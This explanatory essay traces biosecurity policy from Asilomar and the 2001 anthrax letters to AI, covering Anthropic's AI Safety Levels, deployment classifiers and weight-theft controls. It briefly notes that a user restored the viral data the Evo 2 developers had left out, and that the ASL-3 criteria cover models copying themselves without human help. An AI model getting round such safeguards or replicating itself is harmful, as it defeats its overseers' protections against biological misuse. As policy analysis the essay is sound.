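# How past disputes over dangerous biology shaped thinking about AI and biosecurity

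## The main episodes and terms, from the 1970s to AI

Biologists and governments have argued about research that could harm people outside the laboratory since the early 1970s, when scientists learned to join DNA from different species. The arguments continued through a bioterrorist attack, experiments on bird flu, a pandemic and the rise of companies that make DNA to order. Each round produced new rules and terms. Researchers and officials who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone build a biological weapon now use many of these rules and terms, which biologists devised for other problems.

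### The biology in brief

A pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other microbe that causes disease. Official texts often use a wider term, biological agent. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies it to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals or plants, or spoil food and water, whether it comes from nature or a laboratory. The term therefore covers a fungus that ruins wheat as well as the smallpox virus.

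DNA is a long molecule that carries a living thing's hereditary instructions in the order of its four chemical units. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have spliced together from more than one source, often from different species. They usually put it into a bacterium or a yeast cell, which copies the foreign piece along with its own DNA. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Recombinant DNA Technology* gives insulin as an example of a medicine made this way.

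Synthetic biology redesigns organisms to do something new. The examples in the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Synthetic Biology* include yeast that makes rose oil for perfume and microbes that clean pollutants out of soil. Synthetic biologists typically stitch together long stretches of DNA and insert them into an organism, whereas genome editing typically makes small changes to the organism's own DNA.

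Those stretches come from DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence. A researcher sends a company the sequence as a computer file and gets the molecule back by mail. Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that do the same job. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes synthesis as the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule, and so as a natural place for a safeguard. When the only way to get a virus was to take it from a patient, an animal or another laboratory's freezer, guarding the samples did much to control it. Now that DNA can be made from a sequence, the sequence itself is also a concern.

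### Accident and misuse

Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release from laboratories, while biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge and tools.

*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024) describes a failure of biosafety and a case of misuse. The biosafety failure occurred during the SARS epidemic of 2003–04, when the virus escaped twice from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. The misuse occurred in 1984, when members of a religious cult sprayed salmonella on salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants, hoping to make people too sick to vote in a county election. They sickened 751 people, none of whom died.

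The distinction matters because accidents and deliberate misuse need different remedies. Sealed cabinets, filtered air and protective suits prevent accidents, but they don't stop a trained worker from walking out with a vial or a reader from finding something useful in a journal. The remedies can also conflict. Laboratories get safer when they talk openly about what they hold and what went wrong, but a security officer may want to keep that information secret.

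Some events belong under both headings. Resnik recounts that anthrax from a laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed 66 people in 1979. The release was an accident, but the Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons after signing a treaty against them.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

For most of the 1970s, 80s and 90s, the argument over biological research was about accidents. The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 worried that an altered organism might escape, but not much about who might read their papers. Concern that published research could be misused grew after the anthrax letters of 2001.

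In September and October of that year, soon after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed at least five envelopes containing anthrax bacteria to two US senators and to media organizations in New York and Florida. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught the disease, half of them by inhaling the bacteria, and five died. Few of the victims were obvious targets. Two of the dead worked at a Washington mail facility. Another was a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, and investigators attributed her infection to mail contaminated by one of the letters.

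Contamination reached 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms. The Postal Service closed its processing centers in Washington for more than two years and in Trenton, New Jersey, for more than three. The Department of Justice counted 10,000 people who took antibiotics as a precaution, while the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point put the number who needed them at 30,000 or more.

The investigation took seven years and led back to the government's own laboratories. In 2007 the FBI concluded that the bacteria descended from a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense institute in Maryland. Ivins died in July 2008, before he was charged. The Department of Justice closed the case with the finding that he had acted alone, but no court ever tested that finding. A National Research Council committee reviewed the laboratory evidence at the FBI's request. According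 to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee found that the genetic match was consistent with the FBI's account but did not rule out other sources. The committee took no position on anyone's guilt.

Until the mid-1990s, the United States had no law on who could possess a dangerous pathogen. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* recounts that a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, then obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and that Congress passed a law in 1996 regulating transfers of the most dangerous microbes. After the anthrax letters, laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended control to possession and use. The pathogens and toxins on the resulting list are known as select agents, and anyone who wants to work with them must pass an FBI check. *Securing Life Sciences Research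 in an Age of Terrorism*, an essay written for Issues in Science and Technology about five years after the attacks, reports that a few researchers destroyed their collections rather than submit to the check.

Biodefense spending grew after the laws passed. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point estimated that the government spent about $60 billion on biodefense in the ten years after the letters, much of it on research. Whether this made the country safer is disputed, and Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reported that critics thought the spending had done more harm than good. They had some reason for concern, because a larger biodefense research program puts more people in contact with dangerous pathogens, and if the Justice Department was right, the attacker was a biodefense researcher.

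The rules made after Asilomar aimed to keep organisms inside the laboratory while knowledge circulated freely, but after 2001 the worry was largely whether the knowledge itself might be dangerous, as the essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* put it. A committee led by the biologist Gerald Fink set out the standard version of this worry in the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. The committee found that existing rules for genetic engineering might protect laboratory workers and their surroundings but did not address misuse. It identified two risks, that someone might steal a dangerous agent and that someone might use published results and techniques to create a new one.

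The anthrax letters were an example only of the danger from access to dangerous material. Whoever sent them used a strain that laboratories had kept for twenty years, and needed no new discovery. On the official account, the sender was an insider with lawful access to the material. The letters shaped American biosecurity policy more than any other fatal attack, but they are an odd founding case for the fear of published knowledge. That fear had other support. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology notes that the former weapons programs of Iraq and South Africa relied heavily on open scientific literature. AI bears mainly on the danger from knowledge and design.

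### Two kinds of AI

A general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from huge amounts of text and can discuss almost any subject. It matters to biosecurity mainly because it can give advice, such as explaining a paper, helping plan an experiment or suggesting why one failed. A biological AI model learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs molecules. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Chan and colleagues report that a newer model, Evo 2, learned from about nine trillion units of DNA and can generate stretches around a million units long.

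Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models and biological AI models, which Sandbrink called biological design tools, pose different security risks. Language models would mainly widen access, by helping less skilled people do what experts could already do. Biological design tools would mainly raise the ceiling, by letting skilled people make things that nobody could make before. Together, they could put the higher ceiling within reach of more people. Sandbrink described most of this as speculative and asked for careful studies of what AI adds beyond an internet search. Researchers now call this added benefit uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with their other resources.

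Concern about AI and biosecurity began with chatbots. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, distinguishes chatbots from biological AI models and describes attention as having spread only recently to the second kind and to the prospect of AI-designed pathogens.

The boundary between language models and biological AI models has blurred, because language models can now operate the biological models as tools. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude, working on its own, designed new proteins that worked when scientists tested them.

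The distinction still matters for control. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can train it to refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and block users. Developers of biological AI models, as Sandbrink observed, often publish them for anyone to download, and after that nobody can apply these controls.

Both kinds of system produce information. Someone still has to make the designed molecule and test whether it works, and many designs fail. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study as of September 2026 had shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that proved viable in the laboratory.

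### Timeline

- 1972: Governments begin signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons.
- 1975: Scientists at the Asilomar conference agree on safety conditions for recombinant DNA research, after a voluntary pause.
- 2001: Anthrax letters kill five people in the United States.
- 2002: American scientists build poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, without a natural sample.
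- 2004: The Fink report names seven kinds of experiment that deserve review for possible misuse, and the government sets up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).
- 2011–12: Two research teams make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets; the NSABB first asks for details to stay out of print, then supports publication.
- 2014: The US government pauses funding for selected gain-of-function research, meaning here work that could make certain viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause lasts until 2017.
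- 2019 onward: COVID-19 kills more than seven million people, and an unsettled dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory revives the gain-of-function argument.
- 2023 onward: Researchers and governments begin testing whether AI systems could help people make biological weapons.
- 2024: A new US policy brings together oversight of dual-use research of concern (legitimate work whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm) and of pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.
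- 2026: A policy that the White House released on July 28, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), replaces the 2024 one and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." Rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA follow in November.

Gillum (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Safety*, concluded from a similar chronology that American policy has mostly reacted to incidents. Asilomar is the main exception, since the scientists there acted before anyone was harmed. AI developers have also acted on a risk they could not measure well. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) recounts that in 2025 several developers released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological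 weapons.

Government rules have not gone as far. The 2026 research policy applies when someone plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that a computer helped design. It does not prohibit purely computational (in silico) research, even the design of new agents, unless a foreign country or organization of concern takes part. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the November screening rules place duties on companies that sell DNA and on their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

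Biologists and officials designed their concepts for microbes in freezers, experiments that a committee could review in advance, and papers that an editor could hold back. An AI model differs from all three, though it can affect each of them. Which of these concepts have people applied to AI, and do they fit?

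## Scientists pausing their own research, from Asilomar to mirror bacteria

The oldest of these concepts is the voluntary pause, in which scientists who see a danger in their own work stop, meet, and agree on conditions before they go on. Molecular biologists did this in 1974 and 1975, and people who want AI developers to slow down still cite their example.

### The moratorium and the meeting

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford spliced DNA from a virus that causes tumors in animals. They planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory, described the plan while taking a course, and Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, called Berg to object. Berg was annoyed but talked to colleagues and put the experiment off, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study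 written to find lessons for AI.

Few laboratories then had the skill to do such work. That changed in June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference about a much easier method for joining DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards and, by a smaller majority, to make their letter public. The academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment and to take care over a third until an international meeting could assess the risks. The deferred work mainly involved genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and DNA from tumor viruses. Many scientists disliked the request, and nobody could enforce it, but Grace found that everyone complied.

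The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. ISAAA AfriCenter puts the attendance at about 150 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, and lawyers, officials and reporters also came. Boyer later called the meeting a nightmare, and Stanley Cohen, another pioneer of the technique, remembered colleagues who were afraid to disagree. On the last night, a law professor explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt someone. The talk scared the audience, and by several accounts it pushed them toward agreement the next day.

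The organizers did not expect consensus and had planned to issue the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote. Participants insisted on voting and approved the text overwhelmingly, with Cohen, James Watson and Joshua Lederberg among the few who opposed it. The organizers then edited the text further, which annoyed some who had voted for it.

The recommendations ended the moratorium. Most experiments could go ahead under one of four sets of precautions, stricter for riskier work, while a small class would stay deferred. Scientists also agreed to develop weakened bacteria meant to be unable to live outside a laboratory, though these turned out to be hardier than their makers believed.

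### Federal guidelines and a city council

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into its Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules in 1976. The Guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, which most academic biologists needed, but they never became law. Companies had no such obligation, but Grace reports that they followed the rules, often more carefully than universities, because they had more to spend on safety and good reasons to avoid an accident.

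Each institution had to set up a local committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee, to supervise daily work and review experiments on its premises. Since 1978, some members have had to come from outside the institution. A national body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, advised NIH on the rules and on difficult cases. Local committees are still part of U.S. oversight. The government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research requires institutions that propose work with gain-of-function potential to form a review panel of at least five qualified members, and encourages them to include biosafety committee members and local residents.

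In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up Harvard's plan for a laboratory for the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA work. The council held public hearings, halted such work in the city, and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. After months of study, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines plus some extra safeguards. In early 1977, the council put this into an ordinance that applied to everyone in the city, including companies.

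Many biologists had feared this kind of interference, but it does not seem to have hurt them. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) recounts that the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for its pilot plant because the rules there were consistent and enforceable. The city later became the world's leading biotechnology hub. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies without the ordinance, so it doesn't explain much of this growth, but it clearly did not drive companies away.

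Meanwhile, scientists made huge numbers of recombinant organisms and nothing serious happened, so NIH gradually relaxed the Guidelines, as their designers had hoped. Berg and Maxine Singer, another Asilomar organizer, wrote in 1995 that most recombinant DNA experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them.

### What the organizers left out

David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the use of the new techniques in weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Berg later told Grace that this was because the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and a debate about ethics in general would have distracted from the immediate question of laboratory hazards. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* adds that people thought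 the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the weapons question. One working group still warned about military uses and asked for a treaty to ban them.

Baltimore and Berg both think the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right, since the 150 participants could barely agree on laboratory precautions and were unlikely to agree on eugenics. But keeping to those questions meant that the Asilomar rules offered no protection against deliberate misuse, and the convention did not stop the Soviet weapons program. Inf'OGM (2025), a French magazine critical of genetic engineering, quotes the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who complained in 1975 that the meeting had ignored the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings.

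### The argument from Asilomar

People who hold Asilomar up as a model usually assume, though they seldom say so, that experts see a danger before anyone else does, that they can agree among themselves to stop, and that their restraint then earns the public's trust and heads off bad laws that legislators might otherwise have passed. The history gives each of these assumptions some support, but each is weaker than it looks.

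In 1971–74, experts were the first to see a danger in recombinant DNA research. The alarm came from a graduate student, a teacher on a course and the audience at a specialist conference. Grace reports wide agreement that the research turned out to be fairly safe, and continuing disagreement about whether scientists in 1975 should have known that already. Being wrong doesn't make them foolish, because a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions, but it means Asilomar can't show that experts are good at picking out real dangers.

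Baltimore recalled that attendees at Asilomar spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that they assessed only the experiments they wanted to do, and not what companies or armies might do later. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own work was safe and other people's was not. Pollack, who had raised the first objection, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own research.

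**Scientists can agree to stop.** The record is stronger here, because everyone observed a moratorium that delayed their work and that nobody could enforce. It helped that the field was small and few companies had a stake in it. The committee had also kept its list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept the request. And the pause had an end in sight, since the Asilomar meeting was only seven months away. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, doubts that scientists could reach such an agreement today, because fields are larger and competition is fiercer.

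Grace also asks what would have happened if the experiments had turned out to look worse, but can't tell. Participants wanted to get back to work and to keep regulators out, and a sizable minority held that nobody should ever constrain science. Asilomar shows that scientists will wait a few months for permission to continue, but it gives much less reason to think they would abandon a promising field on suspicion alone. Flu researchers paused their own experiments in 2012, and the government that funded such work imposed the next pause in 2014.

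One argument for scientists pausing their own research is that restraint earns trust and forestalls bad law. Berg thought that scientists gained a great deal of trust by raising the alarm themselves and letting reporters attend the Asilomar conference. Congress considered a law on recombinant DNA but never passed one. But Berg attributed the loss of interest in a ban to the prospect of commercial products, which had little to do with restraint. The argument also assumes that outsiders would have written a bad law, yet outsiders in Cambridge passed a workable one. MIRI, the AI research institute that published Grace's study, accepted that the conference plausibly averted regulation but left open whether that was good for society.

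Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how science and law shape each other, have a more basic objection. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), written with Krishanu Saha, they argued that Asilomar let scientists define the question as a technical one about laboratory accidents, which they could then answer. Broader questions, such as which uses of genetic engineering people wanted, had to wait until the technology was on its way, and came back later as bitter fights over genetically modified crops. In *Remembering the Future* (2015), Hurlbut traced how people learned from the story of Asilomar to see science as advancing and law as lagging behind it. On that view, the public can only react to choices that scientists have already made.

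Some of this is hard to test, because nobody knows what a more open process in 1975 would have decided. The closest thing to a test was in Cambridge, where a panel made up mostly of laypeople learned the science in a few months and reached roughly the same conclusion as the experts. This is evidence against the fear that public involvement leads to prohibition. It is also weak evidence against the critics, since the wider process changed the outcome on laboratory safety only slightly. The critics have a stronger case on the subjects that nobody discussed.

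### Mirror bacteria

The best modern test of the Asilomar model concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same hand for each type, with right-handed building blocks in DNA and left-handed ones in proteins. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Ordinary life can't evolve into a mirror bacterium in small steps, so one would exist only if someone built it.

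In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in Science in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems detect microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might barely respond to mirror-image ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack mirror bacteria either. The scientists could not rule out deadly infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought medicines and other defenses could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

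This is a forecast from known biology, and its most alarming parts can't be checked without making the organism. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* acknowledges this, but points out that creating mirror life has hardly any benefit beyond the achievement itself. Mirror molecules are useful on their own because the body breaks them down slowly. One drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Chemists can make such molecules without a mirror organism, so the scientists who issued the warning asked for no new limits on that work.

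Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were giving up their own project. Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working toward a mirror cell around 2018. Most of the group had doubted that the risk was serious until they studied it. They overcame the bias that Pollack described well before they could have built anything. Two of them estimate in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could be 10 to 30 years away. Grace had found no sign that anyone at Asilomar tried to prevent a danger that distant.

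Mirror bacteria only partly support the premise that experts see the danger first. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, pointed to a 1992 letter in *Science* that said mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that anyone hoping to synthesize it should think this through before starting. A *Wired* article made a similar point in 2010. Experts saw the danger early, but for about thirty years no one analyzed it thoroughly, while the chemistry advanced.

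In 1974, Berg's committee asked for a delay until a meeting, whereas Adamala and colleagues asked for a stop with no end date, unless strong evidence shows that mirror life would be safe. The Asilomar rules could start strict and be loosened later because scientists learned something from each harmless experiment. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organization RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach fails for mirror life because there would be few early warnings, and by the first success it might already be too late to contain it.

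Meetings have followed in Paris, Manchester, Washington and, most recently, Singapore in September 2026. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board wants international guardrails in place well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. The United States took the firmest step in its July 2026 policy, which includes a footnote classifying the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal money may not support. A laboratory that fails to recognize and report such work can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

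However, no binding global ban exists, and the American rule does not cover privately funded work. According to the policy, stopping that work would take further legislation. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to involve China and other scientific powers early, and to commit publicly to never building mirror life, even if it suspects someone else is trying.

It is unclear whether anyone is trying to make mirror bacteria. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now pursuing them. Kalra and colleagues say that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both can be true, since a stated goal may be old or distant, but the laboratories' stated goals are a reason not to treat the matter as closed.

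Scientists also disagree about which research to prohibit. Hardly anyone defends building a mirror bacterium, but the steps toward one overlap with valuable research on mirror molecules and artificial cells. Adamala and colleagues would prohibit making a complete set of a mirror cell's genes or proteins. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a panel in Geneva where Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines to a broad framework. Work that everyone agrees to allow can still bring a mirror bacterium closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, assembled a cell-like system from nonliving parts that could grow and divide for a few generations, though it was neither mirrored nor alive in the usual sense. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could bring mirror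 bacteria considerably closer.

The agreement not to build mirror bacteria is holding so far, but scientists have given up little to keep it. Nobody can build one, no company is waiting to sell one, and the scientists can continue most of the research they care about. The agreement will be harder to keep if someone gets close to building one.

### Asilomar fifty years later

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar for The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology. This time the agenda included weapons, along with AI, artificial cells and organisms designed for release into the environment. The meeting produced no common statement, but over the next three months participants drafted separate appeals, which they called entreaties, and published the 27 that at least a tenth of the attendees had endorsed. That threshold was low compared with the overwhelming vote of 1975,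 but it also spared dissenters the pressure that Cohen remembered.

One entreaty condemns biological weapons. Another, on AI and biotechnology, asks developers to build safeguards into new tools and proposes tiers of access to data, loosely modeled on laboratory safety levels. It warns that these tiers would not be enough on their own. A working group on governance wanted rules suited to each stage of development, from the data used to train a model to the production of the molecules it designs.

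The discussion of data centered on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left known human viruses out of the training data as a precaution. According to Rice University, within a month of publication a user had put the missing data back and posted the result online. At Asilomar in 1975, the people who agreed on the precautions were largely the people who would do the experiments, whereas the Evo 2 developers' precaution did not bind anyone else who used the model.

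Critics also renewed the old complaint about who gets to decide. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement, issued during the meeting, that challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose. Although the organizers had invited a wider range of people than in 1975, they still chose who attended.

### When AI developers pause

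AI researchers met at Asilomar, as the biologists had, before they took up the idea of a moratorium. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and others there. They agreed on 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of respondents at the meeting. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles didn't require anyone to stop any work, and no funder made them a condition of its grants, so a signatory who broke them risked embarrassment at most.

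A second set of Asilomar principles appeared in June 2026, also with no means of enforcement. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) say that developers should assess what a model can do before releasing it and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. More than 100 experts took part in the discussions, but the conference's secretariat adopted the text, much as the organizers of the 1975 conference had hoped to do.

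A pause in the older sense came in November 2026, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

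When Grace wrote in 2015, a clear difference between recombinant DNA and AI was that prominent biologists had led the work on safety, while AI researchers rarely did. That difference has shrunk, but the two fields still differ in whom a pause binds and who can check compliance. The 1974 moratorium covered a whole field, whose members published their experiments and knew one another's work, whereas Anthropic's delay covers one company, and its rivals can carry on training.

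*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. The post mentions one outside check, which is that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure makes the delay likely to be real, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company the power to extend it.

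NIH funded the biologists of 1975 and made their recommendations a condition of its grants within about sixteen months. AI companies pay for their own research, so no agency can bind them in this way. Amodei seems to accept this point. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to one in September that called for a slowdown across the industry. In the sequel, Amodei asks Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He is asking for legislation, which many of the scientists at Asilomar had hoped to avoid by restraining themselves.

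## Safety levels for laboratories and for AI models

The scientists at Asilomar ended their moratorium by matching precautions to risk, so that low-risk experiments could go ahead with few precautions while dangerous ones needed a specially equipped laboratory. The idea outlasted the dispute over recombinant DNA, and laboratories around the world now use a scheme of four biosafety levels. In 2023 Anthropic adapted the scheme for AI models.

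### Two ways to contain a microbe

NIH's 1976 Guidelines relied on physical and biological containment. Physical containment uses equipment, building design and laboratory practices to keep an organism in. Biological containment uses a host organism so weak that it should die if it escapes, such as a strain of *E. coli* that needs nutrients it can't find outside the laboratory. NIH graded both kinds and let one partly make up for the other, so researchers who used a weaker host could often work in a simpler laboratory.

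Physical and biological containment seldom fail together because they fail for different reasons. A torn glove, for example, doesn't make a weakened bacterium more likely to survive outside the lab. But biological containment works only when researchers can choose the organism, and studying Ebola usually requires the virus itself. For dangerous natural pathogens, most of the protection has to come from the laboratory and the people working in it.

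Resnik recounts that by 1979 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH had a framework of four biosafety levels (BSL) for work with infectious agents in general.

| Level | Kind of agent | Example | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Harmless *E. coli* | Standard good practice, surfaces that are easy to clean |
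| BSL-2 | Moderate risk if someone swallows it, inhales it or gets it on the skin | Influenza virus, HIV | Sinks, eyewash stations, equipment for decontaminating waste |
| BSL-3 | May spread through the air and cause a potentially lethal infection | Tuberculosis | Safety cabinets, controlled airflow, filtered ventilation, sealed windows and walls |
| BSL-4 | High risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | Ebola virus | An isolated zone or separate building, safety cabinets or air-supplied suits, decontamination on the way out |

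A microbe's safety level depends on how it infects people, how sick it makes them and whether doctors can treat it. For familiar pathogens, scientists can judge these factors from decades of patients and outbreaks. Closely related microbes can need different levels. Labs usually handle influenza viruses at BSL-2, but the CDC handles the dangerous H5N1 bird flu at BSL-3 with extra precautions.

### The lapses of 2014

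In June 2014 a scientist at the CDC in Atlanta prepared samples from eight kinds of dangerous bacteria, including anthrax, to test a faster way of identifying them. According to CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax*, this work took place at BSL-3. The preparation should have killed the bacteria. The samples then went to three BSL-2 laboratories. CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs* reported that workers there had neither the facilities nor the protective gear for live anthrax.

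Eight days after the preparation, a scientist noticed growth on a plate that should have been sterile. The CDC later testified that this plate had been treated for much less time than the samples that left the room, so the bacteria in those samples were probably dead, but nobody could be sure. About 75 workers may have been exposed, according to PBS's *Following anthrax, bird flu incidents, CDC reviews lab safety protocol*, and none fell ill. In ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents*, the agency's director blamed scientists who had not followed a reviewed procedure for killing the bacteria and confirming that they were dead.

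While the CDC was finishing its report, its leaders learned of another mistake. In March the agency's influenza laboratory had sent a culture of a milder bird flu to poultry researchers at the Department of Agriculture. AVMA's *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014) reports that the culture also contained H5N1, and that CDC administrators did not hear about it until July. The CDC concluded that a scientist had probably not followed good practice, that the team had no approved protocol for the work, and that staff did not understand when to report such an incident.

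The same year, vials of smallpox virus turned up on the NIH campus in Maryland. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that they should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, and that these leading government laboratories should have had some of the best safety procedures anywhere.

These incidents happened because people did not know what they had, not because a BSL-3 room leaked. Staff took the anthrax out of its room because they thought it was dead, the H5N1 was shipped as a different virus, and no level applied to the smallpox because nobody knew it was there. A biosafety level helps people who have correctly identified what they are handling. The influenza case also shows the value of a margin for error, since the CDC found that both laboratories had handled the culture under conditions suitable for H5N1.

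The CDC closed its influenza laboratory and, according to MLO's *CDC releases report on anthrax incident*, stopped all transfers of biological material out of its BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. The government asked federal laboratories to review their safety procedures, and in October it paused funding for some gain-of-function research.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASL) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and described them as loosely modeled on biosafety levels. Each level pairs certain dangerous abilities with the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs.

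ASL-1 covered models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as chess programs. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which might give weapons information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

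The safeguards came in two groups. Containment measures protect a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Deployment measures limit what users can get the model to do. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not provide the safeguards for a level.

Anthropic also pointed out that its analogy was imperfect because BSL-4 covers existing pathogens, whereas the higher AI levels covered systems nobody had built. The company compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it."

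Anthropic at first used fixed tests to determine when a model moved up a level. In October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced those tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it could not make that case, it had to apply stronger safeguards. A laboratory follows much the same rule when it treats an unidentified sample as dangerous.

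### The third level in practice

Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The company said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed these safeguards, but preferred to put them in place early and perhaps relax them later.

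The deployment measures deal only with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of harmful material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find flaws in these defenses. It described more than 100 security controls on the model's weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them or would cause a noticeable surge in traffic.

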